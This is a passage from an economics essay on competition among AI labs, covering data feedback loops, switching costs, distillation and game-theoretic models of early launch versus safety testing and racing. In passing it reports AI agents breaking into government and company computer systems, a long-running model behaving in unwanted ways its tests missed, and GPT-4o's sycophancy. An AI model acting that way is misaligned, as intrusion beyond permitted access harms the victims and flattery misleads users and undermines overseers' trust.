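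In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, the market tips even though only the latest period's users reduce costs. This qualifies Hagiu and Wright's argument that a company can't get a lasting advantage from data that quickly lose their value, as Meta's old conversations did. A company's archive becomes less valuable as its data go stale, but the company with the most users still collects the most fresh data.

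### Assistants that remember their users

Memory is the clearest case of within-user learning in chatbots. An assistant that knows a user's job, family and unfinished projects needs less explanation, and the user loses that benefit by switching to another assistant. Hagiu describes the same effect for companies that customise a language model. The model improves as staff use it, and none of that learning goes into the general model that competitors can buy. He calls the result "compounding switching costs", because switching gets harder the more staff use the model.

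Suppose a rival's assistant makes one fewer mistake in every hundred replies, but the leading assistant's memory of a long-standing user prevents three misunderstandings in every hundred. That user will stay, while a newcomer to both assistants will choose the rival. Memory therefore helps a company keep its customers but not win new ones, so it protects a company less when most potential users haven't chosen an assistant yet.

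Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, expects a much stronger effect. He argues that an assistant's value grows more than proportionally with the depth of its memory, so leaving it could feel like "a cognitive amputation". He offers no measurements but proposes studies comparing user retention with and without memory.

Earlier products give some reason to doubt that a lead in data lasts. Nest made the first smart thermostat, which quickly learned what temperatures a household liked, but competitors' thermostats could quickly learn this too. Hagiu and Wright think this helps explain why Nest now faces serious competition. An assistant has more to learn than a thermostat, and people's plans keep changing, so its memory should stay useful for longer. But users can also ask an assistant to write down what it has learned about them, then give that text to a rival assistant.

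Progress in general models can even make personal data unnecessary. People once had to train Nuance's Dragon, the most popular dictation program, to recognise their voices, and it got better the longer they used it. Then other developers trained systems on large collections of recorded speech, and those systems could understand a new speaker with little or no data from that person. Many companies now sell speech recognition.

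### Leads that don't come from data

Users may stay with an AI company for reasons that have little to do with what it learns from them. A software team that uses Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, for example, has to set up permissions, connect the tool to its other systems and test it. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists this set-up work alongside chat histories as advantages that the American labs gained by being early. A company could have these advantages even if it never trained on its users' conversations.

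Size is another source of advantage. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* that a large model costs a great deal to train but much less to run. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. That is $130 per user for a company with a million users and $1.30 for one with a hundred million. Labs had also been increasing the computing power behind their leading models about fourfold each year, so the cost of entering the market kept rising. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the market may become more concentrated, although competition was fierce when they wrote.

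Computing power affects launch dates less directly than data does. Revenue from early customers can pay for it, but so can investors or a rich parent company. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. xAI's progress also suggests that a company doesn't need years of chatbot conversations to come close to the leading models.

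The third possibility is the intelligence feedback loop. If a lab's best model greatly speeds up work on the next one, a lead of a few months could grow even if user data were worthless. Past cases of rivals catching up would then be a poor guide to the future, because they come mostly from a time when people did nearly all the research.

### OpenAI kept its users but lost its technical lead

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Little more than a year later, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4. OpenAI's latest model still ranked first, but only narrowly. In blind comparisons, where people see two answers without knowing which model wrote them, its rating implied it would beat Google's best model about 55 percent of the time.

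OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT accounted for 39 percent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which used OpenAI's models, for another 30 percent. Google DeepMind had 7 percent.

OpenAI had the most users to learn from, and others nearly caught up anyway. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that user data alone create an unbeatable product, though the loop may still have helped, since others might have caught up faster if OpenAI had not had that data. But the same record supports the idea that moving first wins customers. A manager deciding when to launch may not care whether customers stay because of data, habit or a familiar name.

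The market had also not tipped in the way Prüfer and Schottmüller describe. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 seven times in less than 20 months, often soon after a rival took first place, and had cut its price per unit of output by 92 percent. A company with no threatening competitors would have had little reason to do either.

### Do users stay with one assistant?

For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which assistants they had used in the past six months, 82 percent named at least two and 53 percent at least three. Satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek was almost identical. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible.

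That goes too far. Most of the respondents came from technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and nearly 80 percent used AI daily. The figures also don't show how people divide their time between chatbots. Someone who asks ChatGPT fifty questions a day and Gemini one question a month counts as a user of both.

People who use several assistants still affect the data loop, because they give data to more than one company. In the simplest version of Hagiu and Wright's model, the loser gets no customers and learns nothing. If people send their programming questions to Claude and their holiday plans to ChatGPT, both companies keep learning, though about different things.

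The same survey offers weak evidence of a first-mover advantage. ChatGPT users who had started with ChatGPT gave it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who had started with another assistant gave it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge later assistants by the one they tried first. Selection could also produce the gap, since people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it and dropped out of the comparison.

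Software developers can switch AI models more easily than most chatbot users can. Many use OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to different providers. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025, 62 percent a year later and only 23 percent in July 2026. These early leaders lost most of their share of this market in half a year, although their own traffic grew almost fortyfold over the 18 months, because total traffic grew much faster than theirs.

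These numbers probably exaggerate how quickly ordinary users would leave, but even on OpenRouter many customers were slow to move. A study that Taboga cites found that closed models had about 80 percent of the traffic between May and September 2025, at an average price of $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90 percent as well. Some customers who paid more may have needed the extra performance, and others may have wanted reliability or to avoid migrating. Large savings can overcome that reluctance, as when the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

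### Followers with open models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the best closed ones. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Open models make a lead in quality harder to keep, because a newcomer can start from an open model, as Cursor did, instead of training its own. The developer of an open model gives up some of the data loop, since it doesn't see the conversations of people who run the model on their own computers.

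But a good model isn't enough to take the leader's customers. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Anthropic also released a higher-scoring model within days.

A follower may also learn directly from the leader through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If this works well, a company can get much of the benefit of a rival's user data without having the rival's users. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of them to Moonshot, mostly on coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3.

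Taboga suggests that distillation works less well for long tasks. Suppose a copied model has a 1 percent chance of departing from its teacher's behaviour at each step. The chance that it departs at least once is about 10 percent over ten steps and 63 percent over a hundred. Through reinforcement learning, the teacher has practised recovering from its own mistakes, but the copy has mainly seen what the teacher does when things go well. Companies can also hide their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy. Taboga leaves open how valuable proprietary conversations are, because that depends on how cheaply rivals can extract what a model has learned from those conversations.

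### What investors seemed to believe

Share prices give some idea of which companies investors thought a strong new rival would hurt. Taboga compares share price movements around the release of Kimi K3 with those in January 2025, when markets reacted to DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best at a small fraction of the price.

| Change in share price | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
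|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | n/a | −35.1% |

After R1, investors mainly worried that cheaper AI would need fewer chips. After Kimi K3, the biggest losers were two Chinese labs that sold similar models and had few other businesses. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI models but have huge other businesses, fell by less than 1.5 percent.

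Taboga interprets this to mean that customers buy a whole service, and that a rival's model is less of a threat to a company that also has distribution, computing capacity and its customers' trust. The pattern fits this interpretation, but it can't isolate the value of user data, because the companies with the most data usually have the other advantages too. Other news also moved prices in July 2026, including a general fall in chip stocks and renewed escalation in the war between the United States and Iran.

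### Regulators' worry and the case for moving late

Competition authorities have been reluctant to wait for a clear winner before raising concerns. Korinek and Vipra report that in 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission drew attention to uneven control over data, talent and computing power. The same year, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority included access to data among its principles for keeping the market competitive. In 2024 it warned that companies which control critical inputs might restrict access to them. Users' corrections and ratings are a difficult case because a company gets them by serving customers, and a newcomer can't simply buy an equivalent set. Some critics think that regulators acted too late when Google, Amazon and Facebook were growing, and the authorities seem keen to avoid doing so again. Korinek and Vipra caution that regulators could end up "fighting the previous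 war", since AI models differ from those platforms.

The opposite view is that later entrants can have the advantage. DeepSeek estimated the cost of the final training run for R1's base model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, while outside estimates for GPT-4 were about $79 million. Analysts have questioned DeepSeek's figures. Part of any saving came from its own engineering, but part may have come from the free-riding on pioneers that Montgomery and Lieberman described. Character.AI was early to companion chatbots but lost its lead.

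Late movers do best when customers judge products on their current quality and are willing to try new ones. They do worse when the leader uses its time alone in the market to win business customers, who build the product into their daily work. A company deciding whether to spend six more months on testing may therefore have little to fear from a rival's extra data, but much more from the contracts the rival could sign in the meantime.

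## Why would a lasting lead make a company launch too early?

Choi and colleagues study this question with a model of two companies and two periods. Each company has an AI system that is ready to sell but may be unsafe. The company can launch it in period one, or spend that period testing it and decide in period two whether to launch. The company that launches first keeps more of the market. The model works the same way whether this lead comes from a data feedback loop, business contracts or switching costs, so its results don't depend on how much user data are worth.

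A company that has the market to itself earns a profit of 1 per period from a safe system. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period it launches, and the company pays for some or all of the damage. Everyone can then see that the system is unsafe, so the company withdraws it and earns nothing more. When both companies are in the market, they share it, and each one's profit or liability shrinks in proportion.

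If a company waits, it tests its system privately during period one. A safe system always passes, but an unsafe one may pass too, so only a failed test is conclusive.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Chance that a system is unsafe | 0.55 |
| *L* | Liability: what a company with the whole market pays if its system is unsafe | 1 |
| β | Precision of the test: the chance that an unsafe system fails it | 1 |
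| ρ | Correlation between the two companies' risks, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 |
| δ | Weight of period two relative to period one | 1 |
| *k* | Share that an early entrant keeps when its rival enters in period two | 0.9, 0.75 or 0.6 |

The example values are illustrative and don't come from Choi and colleagues' paper.

### When a head start is worth a loss

Suppose the test is perfect (β = 1), so that a company learns as much from testing as from launching. A company that launches alone expects to earn this much in period one:

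*Es* = (1 − λ) − λ*L* = 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10

The two companies' combined profit is highest if both wait. Only safe systems are on the market in period two, so their combined profit in that period is the same whether or not anyone launched early. An early launch just adds a loss of 0.10.

But an early launch changes how the companies divide the profit in period two. If both systems are safe, a company that launched alone keeps a share *k* of the market, instead of the half it would have had if both had waited. Its expected gain from this is

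*Ep* = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(*k* − ½)

Here (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ) is the chance that both systems are safe, about 33 percent in the example. The head start has value only in that case. If only one system is safe, its owner has the whole market in period two no matter who launched first.

The preemption incentive, *Es* + *Ep*, is what a company gains by launching early when its rival waits. The fear-of-missing-out incentive, ½*Es* + *Ep*, is what it gains by launching early when its rival does too. In the second case, the company keeps half of the market instead of 1 − *k*, a difference also worth *Ep*, and bears only half of the expected loss because it has only half of the customers. Since *Es* is negative, a company has more reason to launch early if it expects its rival to do so than if it expects its rival to wait.

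If *Ep* is above |*Es*| (0.10 in the example), both incentives are positive, so each company launches whatever the other does. If *Ep* is between |*Es*|/2 and |*Es*| (0.05 and 0.10), a company launches only if it expects its rival to launch. If *Ep* is below |*Es*|/2, it waits whatever its rival does. The table shows what one company earns over the two periods.

| *k* | *Ep* | Both wait | Both launch | It launches alone | It waits alone | Result |
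|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.131 | 0.287 | 0.237 | 0.317 | 0.156 | Both launch |
| 0.75 | 0.082 | 0.287 | 0.237 | 0.268 | 0.205 | Both launch or both wait |
| 0.6 | 0.033 | 0.287 | 0.237 | 0.220 | 0.254 | Both wait |

When the early entrant keeps 90 percent, launching is the dominant strategy. It raises a company's profit from 0.287 to 0.317 if the rival waits, and from 0.156 to 0.237 if the rival launches. Both therefore launch, and each earns 0.05 less than if both had waited.

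At 75 percent, each company is better off waiting if the other waits, but launching if the other launches. Choi and colleagues call the outcome where both launch a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. At 60 percent, the lead is too small to justify the expected loss, so both wait.

In this example, launching is the best choice regardless of what the rival does only if the early entrant keeps more than about 81 percent of the market. Between 65 and 81 percent, the outcome depends on expectations. For a rough comparison, products built on OpenAI's models had about 69 percent of their market at the end of 2023, though not only because OpenAI was early.

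However, few companies would say their own product has a 55 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose instead that the chance is 10 percent and the liability is 10, or ten times the profit of a good period. *Es* is still 0.90 − 0.10 × 10 = −0.10. But the probability that both systems are safe is now about 86 percent, so a company is much more likely to be around to enjoy its lead. Launching becomes dominant once the early entrant keeps just 62 percent. So even when the expected loss is the same, a small chance of a terrible outcome can produce a race with a much weaker lead than a large chance of a moderate one.

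This assumes that the company would pay the full ten times its profit. If it could go bankrupt after paying 5, *Es* would be +0.40 and both companies would be willing to launch at once.

### Why similar systems make the race worse

AI companies use similar methods and data, and some build on the same open models or train on a rival's outputs. A flaw in one company's system may well be in another's too, so both could fail together. Choi and colleagues find that this similarity also gives each company a stronger reason to rush.

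A head start is valuable only if the rival will compete, and it may not if its system is likely to fail its test. But if the two systems are similar, a company whose own system is safe can expect the rival's to be safe too, so launching first matters a great deal.

In the example with *k* at 0.75, the companies may both launch or both wait. If their risks become identical (ρ = 1), the chance that both systems are safe rises from 33 to 45 percent and *Ep* rises from 0.082 to 0.113. Launching then becomes the dominant strategy because *Ep* is above 0.10. If the risks are independent (ρ = 0), *Ep* falls to 0.051, and a slightly smaller lead would make both companies wait.

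This result is about how similar the products' dangers are, not how similar their quality is. Two chatbots could be equally good at writing code and fail in completely different ways. The model assumes equal quality, so it can't be used to tell whether companies race harder when their products are equally good.

### When each company waits for the other to find out

Real tests miss some unsafe systems. If a test catches 80 percent of them, a pass lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 55 percent to about 20 percent. A launch then reveals information that the test may have missed, and if the companies' systems are similar, the rival learns from it too. This can lead to the opposite failure, in which fewer companies launch early than would maximise their joint profit. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

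Suppose the risks are identical, each system has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, and the test catches 75 percent of unsafe systems. The early entrant keeps 60 percent of the market, and *L* and δ are still 1. Each company's profits are now:

| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 0.069 | 0.160 |
| Company launches | 0.040 | 0.100 |

A company that lets its rival launch first learns whether its own system is safe before launching it. If it is, the company enters in period two and takes 40 percent of the market without risk. Waiting is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies wait and earn 0.069 each. They would earn 0.100 each if both launched.

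A stronger first-mover advantage would solve the companies' problem here. If the early entrant kept 90 percent, both would launch, which maximises their joint profit. So a lasting lead doesn't always push companies away from their common interest, but it does when tests are good enough that waiting would have been the better plan.

A company can also wait in the hope that its rival will fail and leave the market, even if their systems aren't similar. If the risks are independent and there is almost no first-mover advantage, a company whose rival has launched a system that is probably unsafe has a good chance of getting the whole market later.

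"Insufficient" here refers only to the companies' profits. Suppose users gain as much from a safe system as its developer earns, and an unsafe one does damage of 2.6, of which the developer pays 1. In the example above, society then gains 0.04 if both companies launch early and 0.12 if both wait. The companies' reluctance to launch early therefore costs them money but makes everyone else better off. More generally, Choi and colleagues show that when the two periods count equally and the damage is large enough, society does worse if both companies launch early than if both wait.

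The typical failure changes as the chance of danger rises. With *L* and δ at 1, and assuming that companies coordinate on waiting when that is one of two possible outcomes, a race to the bottom can occur only if the chance of danger is below two-thirds and the lead is strong enough. For a race to occur at a 55 percent chance, the early entrant has to keep more than 61 percent of the market, and at 60 percent it has to keep more than 75 percent. At higher chances of danger, companies may launch too little. Above about 73 percent, they wait, which also maximises their joint profit.

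Better testing has a more complicated effect, because it makes waiting more attractive both to each company individually and to the two companies jointly. If the lead is so strong that both launch anyway, better tests only increase the benefit they give up by not waiting.

### Is release the best safety test?

Many AI developers would object that early release, which the model treats mainly as a danger, may be the best way to make AI safe. OpenAI has argued for years for what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually more capable systems and using what people do with each one to make the next one safer. After giving outside developers access to its language models for two years, OpenAI reported that it had learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone. For example, misuse often took different forms from those the company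 had feared most.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. If that were right, extreme caution with weaker systems would make sense, such as when OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019. The company now expects continuous progress, with each system providing lessons for the next, and writes that on this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

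A company without rivals makes it easier to see when this is right. Take a 55 percent chance of danger again, with *L* and δ at 1. If the company launches at once, it expects 0.45 in each period minus 0.55 for a possible catastrophe, or 0.35 in all. If it tests first, it launches only after a pass and expects

0.45 − 0.55(1 − β)

If the test catches 60 percent of unsafe systems, this is 0.23, so launching at once is better. If it catches 90 percent, this is about 0.40, so testing is better. The two options are equal when the test catches about 82 percent. Release can therefore be the best test even for a company that isn't racing anyone, if its other tests are poor enough.

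There is good evidence that existing tests miss problems. OpenAI's evaluations failed to catch GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which behaved in unwanted ways that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company noticed this during limited use by its own staff and paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures and added monitoring that could stop the model mid-task.

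But the company chooses when to stop testing, and it doesn't pay for all of the damage. Suppose again that users gain as much as the company earns from a safe system, and that an unsafe one does damage of 3, of which the company pays 1. Society would then prefer an immediate launch only if the test caught less than about 55 percent of unsafe systems. If the test catches 70 percent, society would be better off if the company tested first, but the company prefers to learn by launching and may sincerely believe that release is the best test. Choi and colleagues would close this gap with higher liability.

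The argument also depends on the company being able to withdraw the system. In the calculation above, launching at once was worth 0.35 because the company could withdraw an unsafe system after one period. If the company can't withdraw it and the system does the same damage again in period two, launching at once is worth −0.20. Choi and colleagues note that the information from an early launch is then worth nothing, since the company can't act on it.

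Even a successful withdrawal only stops further harm. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within days, but it couldn't undo any bad decisions that people had made on the flattering version's advice. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded. And if a system helps someone make a biological weapon, switching it off afterwards may do little good. As the possible damage grows, it becomes better to learn from even a poor test than from a disaster, and the best choice for society may be not to launch at all.

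In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that chooses how widely to use a technology at each moment, and they assume it can't scale back. The company learns as use grows and as time passes, and some side effects take time to appear. Suppose a companion chatbot makes some people dependent on it after six months. A trial with 10,000 users could reveal this before most people had tried the product, but a launch to 100 million users would expose all of them before anyone knew. Holding back at first keeps open the option of stopping. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that when a company's interests differ from society's, the most reliable policy is for regulators to limit how fast use can grow and adjust the limit as evidence comes in.

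Learning from use does not always require an early launch. OpenAI found the problems with its long-running model without selling it to anyone. In its general statement, OpenAI also accepts that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release, and suggests restricting them to secure settings or trusted users. A company can learn many of the safety lessons from a small trial, but it wins customers mainly through wide release. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) describes this conflict. A company that starts with a limited release gives up part of its first-mover advantage, so the stronger that advantage is, the fewer and shorter the limited stages become. Competition therefore undermines the careful form of iterative deployment that the safety argument best supports.

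After OpenAI published its general statement, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, made a related criticism that the post subtly biases OpenAI toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The model shows why such a rule is risky. If a system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe and passes a test that catches half of unsafe systems, it still has a 38 percent chance of being unsafe, even though nobody has proved it dangerous.

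Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still defending the approach in November 2026, after the company's AI agents had broken into government computer systems and those of several companies. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times's reporting, Altman called these incidents lessons and said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. Later that month, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want labs to agree on safeguards that must be in place before each step up. Labs would then need at least some of the evidence of safety in advance.

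### Choosing a date

A two-period model can show whether a company launches early or late, but not how early. In Qi's model, companies can choose any launch date. Their systems improve quickly at first and then more slowly, and better systems do less harm. In the main example, the first company to launch gets 70 percent of the market.

A company without rivals would release at time 2.40, when its system has reached 91 percent of the best possible quality. The best date for society would be slightly later, at 2.64. If a rival plans to release at 2.40, the company can release just before it and take 70 percent of the market. The rival can respond by releasing earlier still, and this remains worthwhile until time 0.38, when 70 percent of the market with a poor product is worth no more than 30 percent with a good one later. At that point the system has reached only 32 percent of the best possible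 quality. If the first company got only 55 percent of the market, the same formula would put the first release at about 1.05, with quality at 65 percent. The size of the lead therefore affects both whether there is a race and how unfinished the first product is.

Qi's conclusion that both companies release at time 0.38 doesn't follow from the model's own payoffs. If one company releases then, its rival would earn about 0.15 by releasing at the same time and about 0.21 by waiting until 2.40. The more plausible prediction is one rushed release, followed much later by a better one. This matters because Qi treats a cluster of releases by four leading labs in November 2025 as striking confirmation of the model.

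### Unequal companies and shared disasters

Choi and colleagues assume that the two companies are identical, but in practice one lab is often ahead. In Qi's version with unequal companies, the faster one releases first, and the slower one can then take its time because it can no longer be first. Qi also finds that each additional rival makes the first release earlier, but this assumes that the first company keeps the same share regardless of the number of rivals.

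Companies also differ in how seriously they take risk. Choi and colleagues mention that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they were unhappy with how OpenAI handled safety. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how such concern could lead a company to launch sooner. If a company believes that its own system is 85 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 percent, it may launch first to keep the more dangerous system off the market. The worse the possible disaster, the stronger this reason becomes. But the reasoning works only if launching first stops the rival, since otherwise there are two risky systems in the world instead of one.

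Tan also drops the assumption that each company pays only for its own failures. The paper is about a race to build artificial general intelligence, in which a failure would be a disaster for everyone, including the company that waited. Suppose the first system to launch has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is, the leader gets 90 percent of a prize worth 20 and the follower gets 10 percent. If it isn't, both lose 100. Launching costs 10. The expected results are:

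- Leader: 0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −15.6
- Follower: 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 100 = −18.4

Both companies expect a loss, but the leader's is 2.8 smaller. If the disaster costs 1,000 instead of 100, the figures become −195.6 and −198.4, and the difference is still 2.8. The cost of the disaster cancels out because a company suffers it whether it leads or follows. Tan concludes that a larger shared risk doesn't deter anyone from racing.

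This holds only if somebody is certain to launch. If both companies could wait, neither would lose anything, and the size of the disaster would matter a great deal. Tan's calculation therefore includes something like the fear-of-missing-out incentive but leaves out the possibility that one company's restraint makes the other hold back too. Tan defends this choice by saying the race is already under way and each side should expect the other to keep accelerating. Tan contrasts this result with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the decision before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results differ more over whether rivals can still influence each other's decision to launch than over the size of the danger.

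In Choi and colleagues' main model, by contrast, a rival's disaster benefits a company with a safe system because the rival leaves the market. That may be realistic for an ordinary product failure, but it's much less realistic for an accident that makes customers distrust all AI companies or leads a government to shut the industry down.

Choi and colleagues also leave price competition out of their main model, but in an appendix they let it reduce profits slightly. When the lead is strong, this widens the range of conditions under which both companies launch even though they would earn more by waiting. The effect on races driven by fear of missing out is mixed.

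The model leaves out safety spending, which probably makes it too optimistic about a race. In the two-period version, a company that launches in period one never uses its test, and what it earns when both companies launch doesn't depend on β. If it could choose its testing budget and expected to launch early, it would have no reason to pay for a better test.

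## Does a race also reduce spending on safety?

Other researchers have studied how much developers choose to spend on safety, which Choi and colleagues leave out. In most of their models, a developer that spends more on safety has less to spend on speed. This research is mostly about a race to build a very powerful AI, where a failure would harm everyone, so its results apply only loosely to companies competing for chatbot customers.

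### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the simplest versions. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

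The precautions a team chooses to take slow it down, and μ determines how much this matters compared with differences in ability. If μ is 10, a careful team will often beat a reckless one because it is more able. If μ is 0.5, a team gains more by dropping all precautions than it could from any difference in ability.

A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival builds one, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster. It can be high even between companies that don't dislike each other, if losing the race would take away most of a company's business.

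Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* whenever the AI works, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But its AI will also be less safe if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the cut costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

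*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this is above 1. With μ at 2 and *e* at 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five choose only 0.4. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from having skimped on its own precautions.

If every team knows every team's capability, the leader has to set its safety low enough that the runner-up wouldn't gain by overtaking it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the leader sets its safety at 0.4. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, so winning would be worth just under 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, so it has no reason to cut. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by overtaking it. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

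With μ at 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger here. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and one that learns a rival is close behind can't be careful without risking its lead.

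More teams can also make the race safer, but only in a narrow case. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take big risks, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. If capability matters a lot (μ = 6) and enmity is 0.5, the chance of a disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

### When it helps to know a rival's progress

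In this model the highest score always wins, so even the tiniest advantage decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep much of the set-up but let luck play a part. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

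1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6 and 98 percent if *m* is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more from each precaution it drops. Decisiveness also determines whether a race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities. In the main worked case, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

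States that learn they are far apart in strength compete less, because the weaker one would gain little by taking risks, but states that learn they are close cut their precautions. In a very decisive race, the behaviour of close rivals matters most, because the smallest cut in safety could win the race for either of them. When luck plays a bigger part, close rivals gain little by cutting safety, so they mostly stop. Under secrecy, a state that knows it is weak, but not how strong its rival is, may take large risks in a race it would have given up if it had known. This danger shrinks more slowly than the danger from close rivals as luck becomes more important.

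Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States quickly built up its own forces. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had only 4 missiles, while it had 40. In the satellite race, by contrast, the gap was small and visible to everyone. The Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the Americans hurried a satellite into orbit four months later.

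These cases illustrate the theory better than they test it, because the researchers chose them to fit. The missile case is also mainly about how many weapons a country builds, not how carefully it builds them.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much a given effort would achieve, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and they spent more on speed relative to safety. If AI follows the same course, publishing the labs' progress could make the race less intense early on but more dangerous near the end.

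Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This matters for AI because a company can have a serious accident without ever being in the lead. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability and enmity is 0.9, giving the loser's precautions as much weight as the winner's reduces both states' safety by 45 percent, unless they would still choose complete safety. Safety falls because each state's precautions lower its own chance of winning, but it now gets only part of their benefit.

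### Dividing the same resources among more companies

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies instead of states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, the industry as a whole spends more on speed, and the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives goes up.

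A much simpler contest than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose an industry has 600 researchers, divided equally among the companies. A company's chance of being first is its share of all the researchers working on speed. Each researcher that it assigns to safety makes its AGI 0.4 percentage points more likely to be safe. The company earns money only if it is first and its AGI is safe. If every company does what is best for itself, the result is:

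| | Two companies | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers per company | 300 | 200 |
| Working on speed, per company | 100 | 80 |
| Working on safety, per company | 200 | 120 |
| Working on speed, whole industry | 200 | 240 |
| Chance that the first AGI is safe | 80% | 48% |

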